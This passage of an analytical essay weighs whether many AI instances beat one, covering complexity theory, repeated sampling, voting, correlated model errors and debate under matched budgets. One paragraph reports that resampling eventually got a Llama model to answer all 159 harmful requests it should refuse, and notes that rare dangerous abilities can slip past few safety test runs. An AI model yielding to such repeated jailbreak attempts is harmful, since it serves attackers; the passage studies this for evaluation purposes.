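These results are about idealised transformers. The proofs assume a simplified form of attention and that the model can look back at everything it has written, whereas a real instance has a fixed context window. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

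Suppose a polynomial number of instances each answer after a single pass, and the scaffold takes a majority vote. The whole system is a circuit with polynomially many gates and a fixed number of layers, so it can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the conjectures hold, one instance that writes a long chain of thought can solve problems that this system cannot.

Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call this the serial scaling hypothesis. They compare a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles, in which people can fill many blanks independently, with one hard puzzle, in which each blank depends on the others. Even when the total work is the same, extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles.

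One of the more rigorous examples from Liu and colleagues is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At each step, eight rules determine every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. This system can carry out any computation, so predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete. They also proved that a process can look sequential without gaining much computational power from its steps. Diffusion models, which produce an answer by refining random noise over many rounds, stay within TC⁰ however many rounds they run, provided the network inside them is in TC⁰.

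Liu and colleagues' hypothesis is more convincing for Rule 110 than for the other problems on their list, which include answering mathematical questions. They acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general even if most cases people meet are not, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Even a hard Sudoku can be split up, with one worker assuming that a blank contains a 3 and another assuming a 7 until one of them reaches a contradiction. The hypothesis also doesn't count against all swarms, because agents that write long chains of thought and build on each other's messages are working in sequence too, but extra copies can't replace those sequential steps.

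### What the imitation takes for granted

The imitation argument assumes that the single machine has unlimited time, that it can save and restore each worker's state without loss, and that the world stays the same while it works.

Greenlaw and colleagues note that any computer can run for as long as its owner is willing to wait, whereas someone has to buy and connect each extra processor. Unlimited time is therefore a reasonable assumption in a theory of what is computable, but a poor one for a real project. One agent would need more than 27 years to do the work that ten thousand agents do in a day, and its owner would replace the model long before it finished.

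The assumption about storage holds if the scaffold saves every token, because the machine can rebuild an agent's cache from the text and the weights. But when the machine swaps A's context for B's, it pauses one instance and resumes another. The argument therefore proves that one chip can do the work of many chips, but not yet that one instance can do the work of many instances.

In principle, a single instance with one context window and a large file of notes could compute anything that many instances could. Merrill and Sabharwal mention earlier proofs that a transformer with external memory can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The instance could even work through the swarm's arithmetic in writing, one operation at a time. But Llama 3 70B does about 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. If the instance wrote ten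 tokens for each operation and produced 40 tokens a second, it would take more than a thousand years to work out the first token of the first agent's first message. It would also have to avoid making even one serious error in that time.

A real instance would instead play the agents' parts in turn from its notes, and the storage assumption then fails because its context window is too small for a thousand agents' histories. It has to summarise them, and may leave out a detail that later matters. It can also remember too much. Suppose agent A writes some code and agent B, which has not seen A's reasoning, reviews it. A single instance that plays both parts in one context still has A's reasoning in that context when it reviews the code, and may accept a mistaken assumption that A made. To imitate B faithfully, it has to lose A's reasoning. A scaffold can arrange that by clearing the context,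 but this starts a new instance.

A single instance that does the work of many in sequence takes longer, and the world may change before it finishes. This doesn't matter for a proof or a fixed set of files, but it does for tasks that involve websites, prices or other people. If a thousand agents each read a different news site at noon, one agent that visits the sites over several days will see different pages. Actions taken at the same time can also have a different effect from the same actions spread out. A server might crash under a thousand requests in one second but handle one request a second for a thousand seconds.

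The imitator could get around this by also simulating the outside world, but it would need a complete description of that world, and nobody has one for the internet. Some properties of a group, like the three-server website's ability to survive a fire, aren't computations, so one machine can't gain them by simulating the group.

### Why speed can still decide the outcome

Extra workers can make the difference between success and failure only when the deadline falls between the length of the critical path and the total amount of work. In the earlier 1,000-step job, the critical path is 50 steps, so no number of workers can meet a deadline of 40 steps. With a deadline of 60 steps, a hundred workers will finish in time, while a single worker will have done 6 percent of the job. With a deadline of 2,000 steps, one worker is enough.

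Greenlaw and colleagues imagine a company that designs a product called a bandersnatch, using a method that takes about a month. Its rivals know only how to try every possible design, which would take 10¹⁶ years, or ten billion years with a million times as many processors. Once the rivals discover the faster method, the company can regain its lead only by working more quickly, so it turns to parallel computers. More hardware rarely makes up for a bad method, but it can decide which competitor wins when their methods are equally good.

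The same is true of a cyberattack. Suppose one of a thousand files contains a serious flaw, an attacking instance needs an hour to check each file, and the defender will replace the whole program in 24 hours. One instance has a 2.4 percent chance of finding the flaw in time, ten have a 24 percent chance, and a thousand will find it within an hour.

The defender can also run a thousand instances, and may find the flaw just as soon. But the defender still has to write a repair, test it and wait for customers to install it, and extra copies may do little to shorten that sequence. If the attacker has fewer steps left after finding the flaw, giving both sides a thousand instances will help the attacker more.

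## What do independent copies add when they never communicate?

In repeated sampling, a scaffold sends the same problem to many copies of a model, collects their answers and returns one of them. Because the copies neither communicate nor divide up the work, this method shows what copies add by themselves.

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

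1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row stays at zero because every attempt is certain to fail. But it is hard to tell a probability of zero from a very small one. Even 10,000 failures in a row don't prove that p is zero, since a problem with p = 0.03 percent would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. The practical question is whether it would do so within a feasible number of attempts.

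Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives an example of a small p. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds about once in a thousand tries. It takes 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

### How far do the gains go?

Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts each, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43 percent. Five copies of the DeepSeek model, each trying every bug once, together fixed 29.6 percent for about $11 in total, while one attempt per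 bug with GPT-4o fixed 24 percent for $39.

Brown and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Coverage can make a model look better than it is if the answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 20 random guesses include the right one more than 99 percent of the time. A working repair to a large program is much harder to guess.

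Some models gained nothing from repeated attempts. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in a set called CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

Coverage of a whole test also rises more slowly than the formula might suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, as expected. The average failure rate over many problems often falls much more slowly, because a few very hard problems remain unsolved long after the rest.

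Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving any problem in one half of a test and a 0.1 percent chance of solving any problem in the other half. Its average chance is about 5 percent, and using that average in the formula gives 99 percent coverage after 100 attempts. The true figure is 55 percent, because the model will have solved nearly all of the easier half but less than a tenth of the harder half. After 1,000 attempts, coverage is only 82 percent.

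Epoch AI found that extra runs helped less and less on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29 percent of 290 problems in one run and 46 percent at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

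Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50 percent of the problems, however many runs it had. That guess could be wrong, because *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem don't settle how many problems would be solved with more attempts. A better model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved about half of the same 290 problems, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs combined, according to figures in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

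McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that the benefit of trying again depends on the task. They let six leading models submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and counted a success if any answer was right. This added 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On FrontierMath, 90 percent of the gain came within three submissions. The submissions weren't independent, because the model could build on its earlier ones. The researchers also tried dividing a fixed budget among separate runs, which worked best on plain questions and worst on tasks that required changing files or software step by step.

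### Picking out the right answer

A correct answer among a thousand attempts is useful only if someone can find it. The scaffold does this by running a verifier on each attempt and returning one that passes. The verifier can be a program that checks every step of a formal proof, or a set of tests for a software repair. If the verifier never makes a mistake, the system's success rate equals its coverage.

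When correct answers are rare, even a small error rate in the verifier can mean that many of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of them but also accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones. About 20 answers will pass, and about half of them will be wrong. Making a million attempts wouldn't change that proportion. Real tests often have other flaws. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same repair. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

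Without a verifier, the scaffold can take a vote and return the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and each copy independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each copy has only a 40 percent chance, voting lowers the chance of a right answer to about 2 percent.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 30 percent of the copies give the right answer and the others scatter among twenty wrong ones, the right answer will probably win. But if 40 percent of the copies make the same mistake, the right answer will probably lose, and adding copies makes that more certain.

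Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, asked up to 40 copies of a model the same question and took the most common answer. This voting raised the score of Llama2-13B, a small model from Meta, from 35 to 59 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. A single copy of the much larger Llama2-70B scored 54 percent, but 40 copies of it scored 74 percent, so the larger model still led when both had the same number of votes. On a chess task, voting raised the larger model's score only from 12 to 13 percent. Li and colleagues call the copies "agents", but in this basic method they never read each other's answers.

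Voting usually stops helping long before coverage stops rising. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 to 98.4 percent by going from 100 attempts to 10,000. Choosing answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, improved much less with the extra attempts. The largest improvement was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

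Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain this plateau. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, and further votes can't change the result. They examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45 percent, and its accuracy had nearly stopped improving by 64 attempts.

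A scaffold can also ask the model to compare answers in pairs, then rank them from the results. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that also revises the best answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains seemed to come mainly in subjects where answers can be checked objectively, and results got worse in more subjective ones. The model's own judgment can therefore only partly replace a verifier.

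### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred opinions

If a hundred copies of a model estimate the cost of a building, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and averaging them cancels much of the error. But if the model was trained on outdated prices, every estimate will tend to be too low, and averaging can't remove that bias.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the copies' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. When k copies have the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average is as precise as the average of

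k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This number is the effective sample size. With 100 copies and ρ = 0.3, it is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million copies would be worth only about 3.3 independent voices.

This formula applies to averages, not to the chance of at least one success. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation (about 0.0007) between repeated attempts at the same problem. Across a whole set of problems, the correlation was about 0.4, because attempts tend to succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. The copies are like independent rolls of the same loaded die, which favours the same numbers every time. Running more copies gives a better estimate of the model's tendencies and will eventually produce even a rare answer, but it doesn't remove the biases the copies share.

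Different models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while Kohli calculated 99.99 percent for independent judges.

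Other studies point the same way:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are more accurate. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, the study covered more than 350 models, and when two of them both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.
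- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent.
- *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of separate AI predictions for trading. Three votes were worth 1.03 independent ones.

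Correlated votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling products were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed any single one. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding one from the same family. Exact copies have even more in common, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

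The correlation also affects whether separate attempts use computation better than one long attempt. In the main example of a mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), voting among separate attempts did better when the correlation was 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking did better when it was 0.5 or 0.8. In experiments on mathematics and programming, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that separate attempts did better than successive attempts in one context, mainly because they explored a wider range of solutions.

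### How similar are the copies' choices?

Copies often make the same choice even when many options would work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and give it any name; 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code.

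Agents in these experiments could often communicate, but they wouldn't have needed to in order to make the same choice. If the model picks "mvp-game-loop" 60 percent of the time in that situation, 18 out of 30 is the expected result for copies that never communicate. Anthropic expects agents outside these experiments to vary more because they will have different contexts and many will run on other companies' models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

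The best-known attempt to measure this similarity is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

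These scores exaggerate how often the models repeat an idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same question will resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. The critics also found repetition in newer models. When they asked 15 of them for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

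Schaeffer and colleagues also complain that the original study had no human answers for comparison. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports a comparison with humans on different tasks. In that study, 22 models and more than 100 people took three creativity tests, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

An engineer can try to make the copies more varied by changing their instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety, while the Duke study found that asking for more creativity helped only slightly. Telling each copy to try a different named method may work better than telling them all to be original, because it gives them different starting points.

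### Is near certainty a new power?

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a thousand independent copies making one attempt each will almost certainly succeed at least once. One copy making a thousand fresh attempts in a row is just as likely to succeed, but it takes longer. Neither repeating the attempt nor running copies in parallel makes anything newly computable.

Epoch AI makes a similar distinction. When a model's score rises because it more often solves problems that some model has already solved at least once, Epoch AI calls this improved reliability. It counts solving problems that no model had solved before as a meaningful advance in capability. By that standard, repeated sampling mostly reveals what a model could already do occasionally.

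The difference can still be decisive for someone with a good way to check whether each attempt worked. An attacker trying to break into a computer, for example, can easily tell when an attempt has worked and may need only one success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests the models were supposed to refuse. Success rates rose with the number of tries, and one Llama model eventually answered every request.

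Safety testers can easily miss such an ability. If a model has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task, five test runs will all fail 95 percent of the time. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds in at least two of five runs, and this model would pass that test about once in a thousand times. Running a single instance about 300 times, one after another, would very probably reveal the ability, so the tester doesn't need a swarm. For an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts, the tester would need about 30,000 runs.

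So the more-of-the-same view is largely right about copies that never communicate. They can make success dependable, but only if the model occasionally succeeds on its own and something can recognise the success. They help much less when the model usually makes the same mistake on a question and nobody can check the answer.

The copies could do much more if they could build on each other's work. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, independent copies need about a thousand complete attempts, on average, for one success. If a verifier could check each step and the scaffold passed every correct step to the next copy, the whole solution would take about 20 single-step attempts.

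## Does a team beat one instance given the same budget?

In most experiments on teams, the agents read and comment on each other's answers, but no verifier checks each step. It is hard to measure whether this exchange helps, because a team also uses more computation than one instance.

A team of K agents that works for T rounds makes about KT calls to the model, so five agents make about 15 calls in three rounds. Researchers have often compared such a team with a single call, usually a greedy one, which always takes the most probable next token. If the team scores higher, the messages between agents may have helped, but so may the 14 extra calls, since repeated sampling raises scores without any messages.

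*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares seven ways of organising GPT-4.1 on ten tests and finds gains on some tasks and losses on others. The seven systems had the same step limits but used different numbers of calls and tokens, so the scores compare whole systems and can't isolate the effect of adding agents, as the paper acknowledges.

A matched budget would make the comparison fairer, but a researcher has to decide what to match. No experiment can simultaneously match all six resources listed in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026): thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and calls to outside tools.

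### Splitting an apparent gain

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, studied debate, a common way to organise a team. Five copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and may revise its own, and after a few rounds the scaffold takes a majority vote. The researchers also took a majority vote on the initial answers to measure what the discussion added. This vote takes less computation than the full debate because it needs only the debate's first step.

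The experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven tests that included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. Across the 14 combinations of model and test, a single run averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, a vote among five runs 74.7 percent and a two-round debate 71.5 percent.

Someone who saw only the first and last figures would conclude that debate helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the apparent gain into two parts:

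debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

Taking five samples instead of one added 7.6 percentage points, and the discussion then reduced that gain by 3.1, leaving a net gain of 4.5 (all calculated before rounding).

Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations, tied in one and lost in seven, with a median loss of 0.8 points. Much of the average loss came from Qwen's arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 percent of the time and the debate 76 percent. Without that combination, the average loss is 1.6 points. These results are good evidence that debate added nothing on average, but weaker evidence that it usually does harm. Qwen's average fell from 73.8 percent after two rounds of debate to 70.5 percent after five.

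The general version of the split replaces the five-way vote's score with the best score that any system without communication could reach on the team's budget. Nobody knows that score, but it is at least as high as the score of any vote that uses no more tokens than the team. If a vote that uses fewer tokens does as well as the team, communication has gained nothing over the best independent method. If the team beats that vote, its extra tokens may be the reason, so a researcher who wants to attribute the gain to communication needs to compare the team with a vote that uses at least as many tokens.

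### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of debate. Suppose an agent has six units of belief in the right answer and four in a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. It reads the answer of another agent with the same beliefs and adds one unit to that answer. Its belief in the right answer rises to 7/11 (64 percent) if the other agent is right and falls to 6/11 (55 percent) if the other agent is wrong. The other agent is right 60 percent of the time, so the average is still exactly 60 percent. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

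Discussion can also weaken the benefit of voting, because agents that imitate each other copy mistakes too. In a simple model of imitation, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proved that each agent's accuracy stays the same on average while the agents gradually come to agree. Once they all agree, their vote is no more accurate than a single agent was at the start.

The martingale argument is weak because it assumes that agents only count answers. A mathematician who spots an error in a colleague's proof doesn't treat the proof as one more vote. If agents can recognise good arguments, their average accuracy can rise. Accuracy did improve when Choi and colleagues changed the debate so that correct answers were more likely to survive from round to round. The martingale result explains why debate failed for these small models but doesn't prove that debate must fail.

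### How many samples does a debate cost?

Counting calls understates the cost of a team, because its members also have to read each other's messages. Suppose one independent sample uses c tokens for the question and ℓ for the answer, and let r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) be the answer's share of the total. Counting the independent first answers as round one, and assuming that each agent later reads only the latest answers of the other K − 1 agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate costs as many tokens as

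k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. The first term covers the calls and the second covers the reading.

Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, and the question and each answer are 500 tokens long, so r = 0.5. The ten calls use 10,000 tokens for questions and answers. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds another 10,000. The total of 20,000 tokens is enough for 20 independent samples, so beating a vote among five or even ten copies would not show that the discussion helped.

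A third round raises the required budget to 35 samples. The budget grows even faster if every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds. Five rounds then require as much as 150 samples, compared with 65 when agents read only the latest answers.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues that earlier work on token budgets did not account for this reading. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's account of the paper, voting did at least as well as debate in 93 percent of the settings where both had the same context window.

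### One instance with the whole thinking budget

Tokens saved on discussion can go to a vote, or one instance can use them to think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single instance with five kinds of team. It matched them on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the question and the final answer.

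The experiments used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two tests, FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, and required finding several facts in sequence. An invented example is "In which country was the architect of the town's oldest library born?", which requires identifying the library, then its architect, then where the architect was born.

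The main comparison was with a sequential team, in which a planner divides the question into steps, each step goes to a different agent with an equal share of the budget, and a last agent assembles the answer. The other teams included a pair of agents that debated and a group with four roles, including a sceptic and a fact-finder. The figures below are averages over the four models and two tests.

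| Thinking-token budget | One instance | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single instance had the best average. The teams won clearly only at 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning by either system. Actual token use was also poorly matched at that budget. Nearly half of the sequential team's average lead there comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the reported thinking tokens were 281 for the team and 84 for the single instance.

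At the higher budgets, debate was nearly as accurate as a single instance but used many more tokens. The budgets were upper limits, and single instances averaged fewer than 1,700 thinking tokens on every combination of model and test, even when allowed 10,000. On FRAMES with the 10,000-token limit, a single Qwen instance used 1,307 tokens and was right 26.3 percent of the time, while the debate used 4,061 and was right 24.0 percent of the time. The token counts for Gemini are less reliable because Google's service could report several times as many tokens as the displayed reasoning contained.

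The one consistent exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single instance at every budget, for example by 47.0 to 41.9 percent at 5,000 tokens. But the reported number of thinking tokens was also about three times as high for debate. When Tran and Kiela told the single instance to consider several readings of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5 percent, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

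The two approaches often failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single instance alone was right on 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and the sequential team alone was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single instance had missed. At other times it drifted away from the question, and in 23 cases it wrote down the right answer while thinking but gave a different one at the end. Choosing the right answer whenever either system gave it would have scored 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for the single instance and 29 percent for the team.

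### Can a message contain more than its source?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single instance to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single instance can see, and M the messages that a team's members pass on. If the team produces M from C, a theorem called the data processing inequality says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can leave out some of what C reveals about the answer, but they can't add to it.

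The proof resembles the argument that one machine can imitate many. An instance that has C could write the team's messages itself and then choose an answer from them as the team does, so it would be right exactly as often. So the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

The argument assumes that the single instance uses its context perfectly. A 300-page report includes all the information in its one-page summary, but a hurried reader may answer questions better from the summary. The inequality also applies only when the agents derive their messages from material the single instance has, so it doesn't apply when agents hold private information.

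Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a long or noisy context makes a single instance perform badly, or when the team uses more computation. To test the first case, they gave Qwen3-30B 1,000 thinking tokens and damaged its written reasoning before it answered. With 30 percent of the tokens replaced at random, the single instance scored 24.3 percent and the sequential team 21.7 percent. With 70 percent replaced, the team led with 22.5 percent to the single instance's 20.0 percent. Blanking out 70 percent of the words gave the team a smaller lead, but adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences never put it ahead. The reversal fits the theory, although few real tasks damage most of an agent's written reasoning.

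Long jobs cause trouble because the context fills up as the agent works. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* reports a test in which agents reconciled a ledger one transaction at a time. One system kept the whole history in a single context. The other passed a short note to a fresh instance every five steps. A fresh instance has less text to keep track of, but the note may omit something it needs. The second system should therefore do better only if the long context would cause more errors than the handovers do.

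The researchers measured both kinds of error separately and predicted that the relay would begin to win at about ten steps. They tested 20, 50 and 100 steps, giving both systems the same thinking budget per step, and the relay's final balances were more accurate at all three lengths. They used one model and one task, and they didn't test the predicted crossover itself. Still, the experiment shows that several instances can beat one on the same thinking budget. The instances had to work one after another, so the advantage came from their fresh contexts.

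### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies, covering 516 versions of multi-agent systems. Five of the studies compared the same teams with both a single pass and repeated sampling. The team beat the single pass in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass had been large enough to distinguish from random variation.

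Eight of the studies compared teams against either repeated sampling or a single agent on a matched budget. Across 474 such comparisons, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they tied or lost in 74 percent of them. The average deficit was 5.1 points against repeated sampling and 1.2 points against a single agent on a matched budget, though the latter figure comes from only two studies.

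These averages describe the nine studies and may not hold for multi-agent systems in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search the literature systematically, and six of the studies were sceptical audits. One study supplied 180 of the 516 systems and had the worst results for teams; without it, the average deficit falls from 4.2 to 2.9 points. Another study reported the best scores its single agents had achieved across several runs, which made the teams look worse. The audit is more useful for showing how much the choice of comparison matters than for predicting how a new team will perform.

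In the ninth study, by contrast, teams scored higher than a vote. Wunderlich and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. With roughly comparable computation, a ten-sample vote scored 68.7 percent and debate 70.0 percent. Mixture-of-agents, in which later agents read several earlier answers and combine them, scored 71.4 percent. The two team methods beat the vote by 2.0 points on average. The study did not match computation question by question, so the lead could partly reflect extra computation, but nothing in the audit rules out a real benefit of that size.

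Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a more tightly controlled test of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. One greedy answer per question scored 40.8 percent, while a debate among five copies over three rounds scored 56.7 percent. The debate used 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 independent samples. A vote among only 16 samples scored higher, at 58.1 percent, and used fewer tokens, at 13,982 per question.

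Before rounding, the debate was 1.5 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead. This makes a large advantage for debate unlikely, but one of two or three points is still possible. A vote on the debaters' first answers would have scored about the same as the full debate and used 78 percent fewer tokens.

The debate also made unanimity a less reliable sign that an answer was right. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent samples.

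### How far do the replies reach?

Most of these tests use short questions on which every agent sees the same text, which limits the conclusion considerably. Discussion can't supply facts that no agent has, and fresh contexts have little chance to help on a short question. The audit includes some programming tasks, on which Kim and colleagues' teams also trailed by 4.2 points, but each comparison used only 20 problems.

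The most striking win for a team in the audit came on a harder task, where a system designed by experts scored 96.5 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for a five-sample vote with GPT-5. Teams designed by software scored between 20 and 63 percent on the same task. The experts' system also had tools built for the job, so its success can't be credited to communication alone. These results don't show that debate helps on the kind of question where the experiments found no benefit.

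A second objection is that the tests rely on weak models, which may be poor at judging each other's arguments. This applies strongly to the studies by Choi and colleagues and by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, whose main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Choi and colleagues repeated theirs with a 32-billion-parameter model, and voting still accounted for most of the gain.

The objection has less force against Tran and Kiela. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1 percent alone and 48.9 percent as a sequential team, so better models had raised both scores but left them nearly equal. But that check didn't include debate, which had done best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main experiment. A newer model that reliably detects errors in another agent's reasoning could benefit more from debate, because it would violate the martingale argument's assumption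 that agents only count answers. It might also detect more errors in its own reasoning, so only a new matched comparison could show which system gains more.

Finally, a team can finish sooner than one instance using the same number of tokens. At 40 tokens a second, one instance needs 250 seconds to write 10,000 tokens, while four instances working at once can write the same total in about a minute. For someone with a deadline, a team may be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate. This advantage doesn't favour debate over voting, because the copies in a vote can all work at the same time, while debaters have to wait for each other between rounds.

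Tran and Kiela's results also allow a rough comparison on time. When the team with four roles had 5,000 thinking tokens, each member could use 1,250, and the team averaged 41.7 percent. A single instance with 1,000 tokens averaged 41.8 percent, so the team did no better in a similar amount of time, even with five times the token allowance. There was also little time to save on these questions, because the single instances usually stopped well before reaching the higher limits. A team could save far more time on a job like checking a thousand files.

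## What do separate memories and separate tools add?

A thousand program files of 10,000 tokens each contain 10 million tokens. Many models can now take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, enough for only a few dozen of those files. The short questions in most of the team experiments were far below that limit.

An agent's context window also fills up with the agent's own writing and every tool result, so a wrong guess from the first hour is still there in the third, next to the facts that refuted it. When the window is full, the scaffold has to delete or summarise something before the agent can continue.

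### Performance drops before the window is full

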